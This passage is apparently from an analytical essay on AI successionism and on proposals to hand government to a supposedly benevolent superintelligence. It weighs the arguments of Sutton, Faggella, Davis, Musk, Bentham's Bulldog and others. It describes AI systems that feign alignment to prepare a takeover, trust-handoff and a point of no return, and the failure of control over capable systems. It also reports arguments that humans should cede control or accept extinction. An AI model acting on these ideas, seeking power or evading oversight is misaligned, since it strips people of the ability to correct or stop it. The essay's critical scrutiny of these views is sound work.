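Insurance would be least reliable against a hostile superintelligence, which would probably try to take the heirs' computers for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of heirs might fight it off. Erler replies that if we knew how to build friendly AI capable of doing that, we could use it to save the humans. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence might itself count as a kind of successor, since humans created and educated it. Erler finds this unlikely, because the AI in most accounts of such a disaster is a powerful tool without consciousness that pursues a badly specified goal.

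The deeper disagreement is about which heirs would be worth having. Lavazza and Vilaça require them to be sentient or rational, so a rational robot with no experiences would qualify. Erler grants that this isn't absurd. If a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires makes someone the same person over time, and a machine can have these without consciousness, people might even survive human extinction as unconscious machines. They could go on acquiring knowledge, finishing their books and satisfying their desires.

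But Erler asks how many of us would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we became brilliant pianists or completed a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If few of us would want that for ourselves, it is hard to see why we should go to great expense to leave unconscious heirs behind. Erler thinks that we would have much stronger reasons to create heirs if we could expect them to be conscious, and that anyone attracted to the plan should start by working out how to test for consciousness in a machine.

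## The view that AI is humanity's rightful heir

The case for replacing people with happier beings fails if those beings can't feel anything. Whether AI can feel matters less to other successionists, because they see it as humanity's heir. They think people carry something valuable that greater minds should one day take over. They disagree about whether it is intelligence, growth, a family line or a process of cosmic evolution, but an heir could carry on most of these without being any happier than we are. Someone who thinks humanity's role was to produce greater minds could see the outcome of Successors as a triumph even if the trillion AI systems felt nothing.

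Elon Musk, an opponent of the view, attributes its best-known statement to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, described a 2015 argument with Page about AI when he testified in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, a company he had helped to found. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes the testimony. Musk said that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine so long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

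Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls Musk's account of the argument an "oft-told story". It helped his case, since he was explaining why the world had needed OpenAI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed the argument, gave a milder account in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if nobody tried to stop or enslave it. Both accounts include the charge of speciesism, but only Musk's has Page accepting human extinction outright.

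### AI systems as our descendants

The view's language of parents and children comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people had come to pass on more through culture than through genes, and that machines would soon be able to keep that culture going without us. He expected them to displace humanity and wasn't much alarmed, because he thought of them as our progeny. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

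The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the descendants we would have anyway. Even without advanced AI, our descendants would grow stranger over the centuries. They would probably hold some values that would shock us, and we would have no more say in their affairs than people of the year 1000 have in ours. Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. AI might bring the changes sooner, but few of us think we are entitled to keep our distant descendants exactly like us.

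Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), thinks we can choose whether to count AI systems as family. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said we could celebrate them as our offspring or be horrified because they aren't us. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about should be a choice. But if it is a choice, calling AI systems our offspring can't persuade anyone who chooses differently.

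Patel objected that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor. The Nazis were human, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them just because they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people have never had much control over nuclear weapons or governments, and that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". That may be a reason to want some change, but as Patel pointed out, a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

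The comparison with children has another weakness. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and the children usually take over as this happens. AI systems might displace people who would otherwise have lived for decades more. A mother can be glad that her son will outlive her without agreeing to let him kill her. AI heirs could also displace the human children that people would otherwise have had, and someone can welcome AI heirs without agreeing to give up having human children.

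The case for AI as our heir also depends on what it would inherit, since humans build bridges too and don't consider them their children. Ginevra Davis argues in *The Silicon Man* (Arena, 2026) that AI systems inherit our thoughts. Developers train today's models on trillions of words and word fragments, from great novels to stray social media posts, so a superintelligence would carry small impressions of nearly everyone who has ever posted online. An anonymous AI company researcher quoted in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) thinks it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because in some sense the human spirit would live on in these systems.

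Sutton expects the best AI systems to be much less like us. He thinks models trained on human text are a dead end and will be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. His example is AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor by doing without human knowledge. If he is right, the most capable heirs may inherit the least from us. Davis's argument for kinship would then fail for the systems Sutton expects to succeed us, and the only remaining basis for kinship would be that humans started the process.

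Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) imagines sending machine "descendants" to the stars. It concedes that people would find it hard to identify with these machines and proposes making them as close to human as possible. That might strengthen the sense of kinship, but it would limit the freedom to design better minds, a freedom that attracts Sutton.

A gentler version of the analogy avoids the worst of these problems. If everyone alive lived out their lives, as in Successors, nobody would die for the sake of the heirs. Sutton also agreed with Patel that we should teach AI systems good general principles, as we do children, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". These conditions make the view far more humane, but they also make succession harder to bring about, because billions of people would have to give up having children, and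 many want grandchildren.

### Whether we should welcome what we can't prevent

Sutton's main argument is that succession is coming whether we like it or not. It has four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for the whole of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
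4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that control will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because countries can sometimes cooperate without agreeing on how to run the world. For example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Cooperating on AI is harder, since AI is far more useful than those chemicals and a country that held back might fear falling behind its rivals. The fourth step fits the history of humans and other animals better than it fits human politics, where the cleverest people seldom rule. But the comparison with animals may be the better one, because the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and us might be much larger than the gaps between people.

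Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that anyone should welcome the result. Everyone will die, but we don't conclude that death is good, or that it might as well come this year. How and when the succession happened would also matter a great deal. A takeover that let existing people live out their lives would be far better for them than one that began with Sudden Death.

Although Sutton considers succession inevitable, he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly, and that he was asking how we should feel about it. If we can't stop succession, there is little point in trying, and people might do better to think about which kind of successor they want. Sutton also warns against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first". People disagree about how the world should develop, so attempts to settle its whole future could lead to conflict.

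This is his best reply, but it applies to successionists too. Someone who builds a superintelligence and lets it take over settles the future for everyone else, including people who wanted humans to stay in charge. If the worry is that some people will impose their plans on others, an irreversible handover doesn't seem to avoid it.

Calling an outcome "inevitable" can also blur the difference between what one person can do and what everyone can do together. In an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk said that no individual can stop the race to build AI, so the choice is between watching and taking part (an edited Chinese translation appears in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, 2026). He may be right about individuals. But if every developer reasons this way, each will build AI because the others are building it, and a race they could have stopped together will seem inevitable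 to each of them.

### Whether evolution gives us a purpose

Sutton asks his listeners to set aside the human point of view for a moment and take that of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. He calls living things replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for instance, without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton thinks we are now entering an age of design, in which minds that understand how they work will design other minds. He considers this one of the great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of our part in it.

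Others describe a similar progression. On The Trajectory, a podcast about posthuman intelligence, John Smart compares advanced AI to the emergence of cells or brains, and says that intelligence develops through constrained stages rather than evolving at random. Brian Swimme, another guest on the podcast, regards humanity as one expression of a much larger creative process, and asks how we might take part in it wisely rather than how to stay relevant forever.

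Davis turns the progression into an account of the meaning of life. Carbon is suitable for starting life because its bonds are stable enough to last but weak enough for lightning or sunlight to break. Silicon is suited to digital computers, but computers can't assemble themselves, so evolution had to produce carbon-based minds before there could be digital ones. She thinks our purpose may be to build superintelligence ("man evolved to mine the silicon"), which could then look for whatever meaning the universe has.

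She compares this purpose to that of a finch's beak, which is for cracking nuts even though nobody designed it. But the beak has that purpose because ancestral finches used it to crack nuts and left more offspring as a result. No ancestor of ours left more offspring by building a superintelligence, so the same reasoning can't show that building one is our purpose. Intelligence helped our ancestors find food, avoid danger and get along with one another. If it also lets us build superintelligence, that is a side effect, however large.

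Davis also suggests that a species' purpose might be the most important thing it actually does. By that definition, almost any outcome would be our purpose if it were important enough. If a nuclear war ended all complex life on Earth, and nothing else we did mattered as much, our purpose would have been to end that life.

Davis sees part of the problem herself. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. That would explain why they exist and what they are for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. Davis therefore requires a purpose to be good as well as cosmic in scale and personal to us, and she calls the claim that superintelligence would be good the "most tenuous" part of her case. She argues that digital minds needn't have worse moral judgement than ours and might notice things we have missed. That is possible, but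 their judgement might also be worse. If the successor's goodness has to be shown separately, the story about carbon and silicon adds very little to her case.

The evolutionary record doesn't show a clear trend towards intelligence. Bacteria are still far more numerous than animals with large brains, and many parasites have lost organs their ancestors had. Even if there were a clear trend, we would need a reason to follow it, since natural selection also produced smallpox, which people were right to eradicate.

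A more modest argument is that earlier transitions, from single cells to animals and from animals to people, led to nearly everything we value. If our ape ancestors had prevented the arrival of humans, there would have been no music or science. Perhaps we would be making the same mistake by preventing AI from succeeding us.

This argument deserves some weight as a warning against assuming that nothing better than humanity is possible. But it relies on a biased sample, since we judge the earlier transitions as the species that came out ahead, and the Neanderthals might have judged one of them differently. It also gives no basis for deciding which of the many possible AI systems would be the next improvement, and unlike any ape before us, we can choose between them.

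### Growth, entropy and intelligence

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The movement wants to develop technology as fast as possible. Vox quotes him calling it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Verdon bases e/acc on a physical theory that matter with a supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and release it as heat. He sees life and civilization as products of this tendency and wants people to help it along. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

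Releasing energy as heat produces entropy, which is roughly a measure of how spread out energy is. If producing entropy were what made a civilization valuable, the results would be absurd. A planet that absorbs sunlight and radiates it back into space produces entropy at a rate roughly proportional to

P × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

where P is the power it absorbs, T₁ is the temperature at which it radiates and T₂ is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 kelvin. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates at about 255 kelvin. Suppose someone painted the whole planet black, land and sea alike. It would absorb all the sunlight and radiate at about 278 kelvin. By this formula it would produce about 30% more entropy, even though almost everything on it would be dead.

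Verdon could fairly reply that he wants a larger and more capable civilization, and that entropy is a by-product of it. But then the goal no longer comes from physics. Tumours grow too, so we need some other standard to explain why a growing civilization is better.

Intelligence as a goal has the same problem. Sutton favours the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A machine can meet this definition whether or not its goals are worth achieving. One that turned the galaxy into computers to calculate more digits of pi could be extremely intelligent, but it would be a poor replacement for humanity. Davis might say that a greater mind would find better goals, but then we should value it for finding them and not for its intelligence alone.

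Complexity is no better a standard on one common measure, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce something. A computer can compress English prose to a fraction of its length because prose contains patterns, but it can hardly compress a random string of letters. By this measure, a library of random letters is more complex than a library of real books of the same size. Mathematicians have proposed measures that give low scores to both randomness and simple repetition, and these come closer to what people admire in living things. But anyone who picks a measure because it ranks books above noise is relying on human judgements of value, which a cosmic standard was supposed to replace.

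Successionists needn't maximize any single quantity. Most people value knowledge without wanting to turn every park into a library, and someone could value intelligence or growth in the same way. This is a good answer to the extreme cases, but it also weakens the argument for replacing humanity. If machine intelligence is one good thing among many, human life can be another, and the universe may have room for both.

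Dan Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, has tried to say what would make a successor worth having. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him describing a "worthy successor" as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. The word "subsequently" is doubtful, because being hard to kill doesn't give something moral value, as the example of drug-resistant bacteria shows.

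Faggella therefore looks for two further traits in a successor, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future*, a Today's General Counsel report on a symposium he held in San Francisco in June 2025. It should be conscious, and it should have autopoiesis, a biologists' word for a system's ability to produce and maintain itself. He hopes that such a mind would go on discovering new kinds of value. Requiring consciousness rules out Bostrom's society of marvels that nobody experiences, and requiring autopoiesis would presumably rule out a galaxy of unchanging bliss. But a mind could have both traits and be miserable or cruel, so they can't be enough, and they leave open whether its values would also have to resemble ours.

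About 100 people came to the San Francisco meeting, including staff from major AI labs. Davis spoke there in favour of "cosmic alignment", which means designing AI to pursue values people don't yet understand, because she thinks building human values into it may be futile. Another speaker, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson, warned against creating AI without understanding consciousness, since we might make beings we can't control or trust. Faggella requires a successor to be conscious, which would be hard to check without such an understanding.

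At a second symposium, in New York in September 2025, Faggella asked whether we should tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". Vox reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry it further. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for coming. The torch image fits Carson's view about as well as Faggella's, because one torch can light another without going out. AI could spread consciousness through the galaxy while people kept living on Earth.

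### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk told the court that Page's indifference to extinction was "insane", but some of his own statements sound rather like Page's. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system when the computer is switched on. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, and this time he didn't say he hoped otherwise. By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was suggesting that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as success for humanity, though he still had concerns about safety.

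On one reading, Musk has become a successionist. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* treats the 2025 post as almost a statement that humanity's purpose is to create an AI that will supplant it. Davis reads the same post more sympathetically. She thinks Musk spent ten years trying to reconcile his hopes for humanity with the arrival of superintelligence and finally gave up, but she also hears some awe at the process. The October 2026 post fits both readings, since people who expect to lose a contest may look for a way to see the loss as a victory.

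Other evidence supports a more pro-human reading of Musk's views. In January 2026, Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, reported that Musk presented his companies as the way to save humanity, which he thinks may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Gizmodo reports that he has also said AI should optimize the future for "neurotransmitter tonnage", and that an AI with this goal would want higher birth rates and would take humanity to the stars. Taken literally, this is a terrible goal, because tanks full of dopamine would satisfy it, but it at least favours creatures with brains over silicon chips, which contain no neurotransmitters.

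In an interview with Isaacson, broadcast two weeks after IBTimes UK described the October post, Musk doubted that people could keep control of machines a million times more intelligent than they are. According to Huxiu's summary, he expects superintelligence to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling us. But he wants developers to give AI a love of truth and curiosity about the universe, so that it will find human civilization worth preserving. He had earlier compared AI in court to a "very smart child" that you can't control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

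It seems that Musk accepts disempowerment and would regret extinction, though how much he would regret it is less clear. In another interview he called himself "very pro-human", but said it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk would still want to be there to see it. Someone who shared Page's view could accept most of this, except the wish to keep people around.

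### Who accepts extinction and who accepts only loss of control

The leading figures differ both in what they value and in what they are prepared to see happen to people.

| Person | What should carry on | What may happen to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Human culture, in machine descendants | Gradual extinction |
| Page, as Musk tells it | Digital life | Extinction |
| Hanson | A line of descendants, biological or artificial | Loss of control |
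| Sutton | Intelligence, increasingly by design | Loss of control, preferably by consent |
| Faggella | Consciousness and the growth of new kinds of value | Extinction, if the successor is worthy |
| Verdon | The growth of intelligence and civilization | Unclear, but the future needn't be biological |
| Davis | The search for meaning | Extinction, which needn't make human life meaningless |
| Musk | Intelligence and consciousness | Loss of control |

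It is uncertain whether Verdon holds this view, because someone can have no allegiance to biology without wanting people gone. Vox takes his position to mean developing AI even at humanity's expense, but the sentence it quotes from him doesn't go that far. Others accept being replaced only under certain conditions. The astronomer Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence in an episode of The Trajectory whose title includes the words "if they're conscious, we should step aside". According to the podcast's summary, he thinks losing our species would be less of a tragedy than missing the chance to start a more diverse and potent future.

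Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes these people from another group in Silicon Valley who want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Many in this second group object strongly to independent AI systems taking over, but they may still accept the end of *Homo sapiens*. Sutton's argument covers both possibilities, because he expects power to pass either to AI or to augmented humans. The difference might not matter much to someone who didn't want to be augmented.

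Torres also doubts that people who accept a takeover by superior beings can expect ordinary humans to survive it. Torres thinks our species would soon die out, whatever the people who built the successors had intended, because we would be of no economic or scientific use to these beings and would keep using land and energy that they could use for something else.

Losing control to AI might not lead to human extinction. People keep nature reserves that earn them nothing, and AIs that controlled a galaxy could spare one planet while giving up very little, but they would have to want to. Hardly anybody wishes chimpanzees harm, yet they are endangered, mostly because people have cleared their forests, hunted them and spread diseases to them while pursuing other aims. Anyone who accepts loss of control but not extinction is therefore relying on the new rulers to care about us for as long as they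 rule.

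## The case for handing control to a benevolent AI

Many people want humanity to survive but would still let AI govern it. The essayist Scott Alexander defended this position in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), and Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarizes how he distinguishes it from successionism. Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests. Supporters of a handover put human interests first, but think AI systems in control might serve those interests best if the systems are aligned, meaning that their goals match the ones people meant to give them. Alexander finds this view plausible.

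The welfare totals for the four scenarios don't account for who is in control, so they are no reason to oppose a handover. Opponents must point to something the totals leave out, or doubt that the good lives would last.

### Government as a service

Alexander thinks of government as a service that people might automate, as they have automated others. If government is only a service, a tax office or a court need only be quick and fair, and it matters little who does the work.

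He describes several arrangements, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's Kemalist army saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it removed several elected governments. A night-watchman state protects people from force and fraud and leaves everything else to them. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, would presumably hold a familiar kind of office. If voters could dismiss an AI president after four years, it would have a great deal of power, but humanity would keep control of its future. Humanity would lose that control to a god, because nobody could dismiss it.

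In the God version, people would ask an AI of godlike ability to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes this line in *Handing over humanity* and thinks Alexander favours this version, though she isn't certain. Alexander says people must first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned.

The argument depends mostly on the AI being benevolent. Suppose an AI wants exactly what we want and knows far more than we do. If we told it where to build a hospital, we would either choose the site it had already chosen or choose a worse one. Our instructions could never improve the result. By leaving decisions to the AI, we could lose only the act of choosing, and people disagree about how much that is worth.

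Teslo found few concrete accounts of how a handover would work. She thinks the most concrete is *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety.

### Why refusing better decisions might cost lives

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing control to AI, expecting it to make better decisions than people. The blogger argues that developers can build AI with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped people without such aims. AI could also be far more intelligent than people, and it could act in time when a new technology creates a threat that develops too fast for people to respond.

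Bentham's Bulldog adds that almost every past society did terrible things without realizing they were wrong, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people because of their race or sex, and that ours is unlikely to be an exception. We may be making such a mistake about wild animals, whose suffering hardly anyone considers, and we might make a worse one about digital minds. The blogger guesses that a future without a handover would have less than 10% of the value of one arranged as a fair compromise between reasonable moral views, which would itself have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. If so, keeping humans in control would lose over 99% of the possible value, which is why someone might see it as the reckless option.

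A more everyday version of the argument appeals to lives saved. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others as thinking that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Proponents compare this to driving, arguing that people should drive much less if driverless cars are safer. Suppose an AI would save 10 more patients in every thousand than doctors do. A hospital that treated 50,000 patients a year and refused to use it would lose 500 people a year whom the AI would have saved.

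This is a strong argument for using AI in medicine and transport, but a weaker one for letting AI govern. With self-driving cars, everyone agrees on what a crash is, regulators can compare millions of journeys and take the cars off the road if something goes wrong, and passengers still choose the destination. A government has to choose goals for a whole society, and nobody can test handing control to an AI a thousand times to see how often it turns out well.

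People could also take an AI's advice and keep the final say. Handing over control would then improve on advice only when people were too slow to act on it or chose to reject it. When people are too slow, they can delegate limited decisions, as we already do with circuit breakers. When people have heard the advice and rejected it, it is hard to argue that overruling them helps them.

A supporter can answer that people sometimes want to be overruled. Voters accept constitutions and independent courts because they know they may be tempted to do something they will regret. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that advice would be enough, because people would probably carry on as before even if a superintelligence told them that wild animals' suffering mattered enormously. Even if that is true, an AI that governed for the animals' sake against everyone's wishes would no longer put human interests first,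 which was how Alexander distinguished handover from successionism.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached a wider audience after Teslo, a scientist and writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, published her essay on 11 November. It opens with an unnamed man building AI at one of the big labs, who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. She found that many people in San Francisco saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities, but she thought the promised utopia looked more like a dystopia.

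Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has called handover the "silent consensus". He told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." The man Teslo met, for example, expects a handover but would prefer something else, so he is not a supporter.

On 25 November, Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against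 Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Executives at rival companies publicly took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with handing society over to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Mills reports that talk of surrendering decisions frustrates some AI leaders, who fear it will feed a public backlash, so these statements may reflect commercial worries as well as conviction. Mowshowitz suspects that the criticism came largely from OpenAI and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write code already lets it make some decisions.

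Amodei then denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover. He distinguishes between automating tasks, which he favours, and handing over government, which he doesn't. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else he knows Amodei to have said in public. The remarks Mills collected are more varied:

- In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", Amodei said, people will want to turn decisions over to AI.
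- There will also be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.
- AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists.
- Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first.
- In one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.

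Leading a research project is a task, even if the AI gives people orders. The last item is harder to reconcile with his distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei raised it only as a possibility in a 2024 essay and did not propose it.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. According to Parekh, one of these leaders, co-founder Tom Brown, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". That is better evidence of opinion inside Anthropic than of what Amodei wants. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reads Amodei's 2024 essay as describing loving, paternalistic machines that do everything essential while people enjoy the benefits. That is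 also an interpretation, though a reader of the essay could easily reach it.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has rejected Ball's account of a silent consensus and disavowed the view itself. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also thinks people should keep control. Nobody in this dispute has shown that Anthropic plans a handover. Mowshowitz thinks most companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and hope people and wiser AI systems will work something out together.

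In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasts, distinguishes decision-handoff, in which AI systems in effect make the decisions, from trust-handoff, in which they could betray us and we trust them not to. He thinks trust-handoff usually happens first. In *AI 2027*, an imagined account of the near future, AI systems take over the world in one ending, and he places the point of no return around September 2027, possibly long before the takeover itself. A company could therefore sincerely refuse to let AI govern and still lose the ability to stop it.

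### Whether people have a right to rule themselves

You could reasonably want to choose your own career, home and spouse even if someone else might choose better ones for you, and many people feel the same way about governing their country. Mills quotes a religious version of this view from Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A secular version is that people who must live under common rules are entitled to a say in making them, even if an outsider could make better ones.

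John Stuart Mill gave another reason in 1861. He thought that people ruled by a perfectly wise and good despot, with no say in their common affairs, would stop thinking about those affairs and become passive and narrow in their sympathies. An AI ruler might be able to prevent this, for instance by leaving people plenty of local decisions. But if people knew that it would step in whenever a decision mattered, they might come to see their councils and elections as a game.

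Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. We already hand most decisions to elected representatives, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must approve new treatments for it. These comparisons support a temporary handover better than a permanent one, because voters can remove their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse treatment.

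Another reply is that if digital minds are sentient and vastly outnumber people, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise almost everyone. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that one of the better routes to a handover would be to give political rights to digital minds, who would then come to make nearly all decisions. Bostrom once estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. If AI rule increased the chance that those minds would be treated well, even by one in a million, then in expectation a billion of them would benefit for each person who lost the power to decide.

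The arithmetic is right, but a contractualist such as Scanlon wouldn't add up benefits this way. The argument also depends on digital minds being sentient and voting according to their own opinions. If each copy of a mind had a vote, someone with enough computers could decide an election by choosing which minds to copy.

Consent would make a handover more legitimate. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into these plans. A referendum might provide it for people now alive, and would be far better than a company acting alone. But people born a century later would have had no say, and if the handover were permanent, they could never vote to undo it.

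### Living at a ruler's pleasure

Elon Musk has long predicted that people will become like "pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. A well-kept Labrador has food, medical care and company, and may be happier than many people, but it depends entirely on its owner.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with that dependence by defining freedom as not being dominated. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life whenever they like without answering to you. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. By this definition, a benevolent AI that nobody could restrain would dominate everyone, even if it never did anything they disliked. Kokotajlo's trust-handoff is also domination in this sense, so the objection applies before AI has taken over any decisions.

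One reply to Pettit's objection is to make the AI answerable. The objection would be much weaker if people could dismiss an AI president, or if the AI had to obey courts it didn't control. This reply would favour Alexander's more limited arrangements over a god. But it works only while the restraints hold, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that controlling sufficiently capable systems becomes infeasible.

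Bentham's Bulldog proposes a smaller version of Bostrom's preserve, in which humans get full control of the solar system while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. But if people couldn't stop the AI from cancelling this arrangement, they would control the solar system only as long as the AI allowed it.

A supporter could also say that freedom in Pettit's sense is a luxury. Most people have lived under rulers they couldn't dismiss, and nearly all of them would have preferred a kind ruler to a cruel one. A person facing famine might gladly trade a vote for food. People in a rich democracy have less reason to make that trade, unless they think human rule is about to end in disaster.

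### Whether anyone could verify that an AI is benevolent

Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI is benevolent enough. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving power to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and sets conditions that AI should meet before we hand over most critical decisions:

- There is strong evidence that it isn't scheming, either from consistently friendly behaviour when it could misbehave or from studying its internal workings.
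- It is better at moral philosophy than the best humans, and cares about getting the answers right.
- It is willing to change its values in response to good arguments.
- Its preferences are otherwise stable, unlike those of current systems.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it will make, which for most decisions means immensely more intelligent than us.
- It has made good decisions when less was at stake, such as running a company, and has then spent a period advising people on the most serious ones.

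This list is sensible and much stricter than what anyone requires of a human president. But an AI that wanted power would have every reason to pass. In the *AI 2027* ending, the systems prepare their takeover by pretending to be aligned. Years of good behaviour while people can still switch an AI off are only weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. Studying its internal workings might provide better evidence, if people understood what they found.

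Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving power to a group of AIs from different companies, which could act only when they reached some sort of agreement. This would help if their faults were independent. If each of three AIs had a 10% chance of hidden bad aims, and one sound AI could block the others, the chance of disaster would be 0.1%. But if similar training meant that either all three had bad aims or none did, the chance would still be 10%. A group would also make it harder for one company or government to seize power through an AI loyal to it.

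People also disagree about when to hand over control. Redwood Research considers it safest to defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, presumably because weaker systems are easier to check. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only once AI was immensely superior. Waiting for a more capable AI improves its decisions but makes any deception harder to detect.

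How sure we need to be depends on the alternative. Suppose that human rule has a chance r of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, that AI rule has a chance q of doing the same, and that life under a good AI would be g times as good as under people. A handover then has the higher expected welfare when

q < 1 − (1 − r)/g

The table shows the highest risk from AI rule at which a handover still breaks even.

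| Risk under human rule | Life no better under AI | 10% better | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 75% |

Someone who thinks human rule is very dangerous can tolerate considerable doubt about the AI. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction at 10% or higher. Much of what they fear is superintelligence itself, so that figure is not simply the risk under human rule. A handover doesn't remove the danger from superintelligence, since it requires building one and trusting it. The formula also leaves out the value of self-government, so anyone who values it should demand a lower risk than the table shows.

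### Whether people without power would stay safe

If Torres is right that superior beings would soon replace the humans they lived alongside, accepting disempowerment means accepting extinction a little later. That prediction is most plausible if the AI is indifferent to us. Supporters of a handover propose an AI that cares about us, which would have reason to keep us alive even if we weren't useful to it.

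The AI's care would have to last a very long time, though. If there were a 1% chance each century that the AI stopped protecting people, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years under its rule. At 0.1% a century, the chance would be 90%. Human governments might do no better, but people who still had power could respond when one failed.

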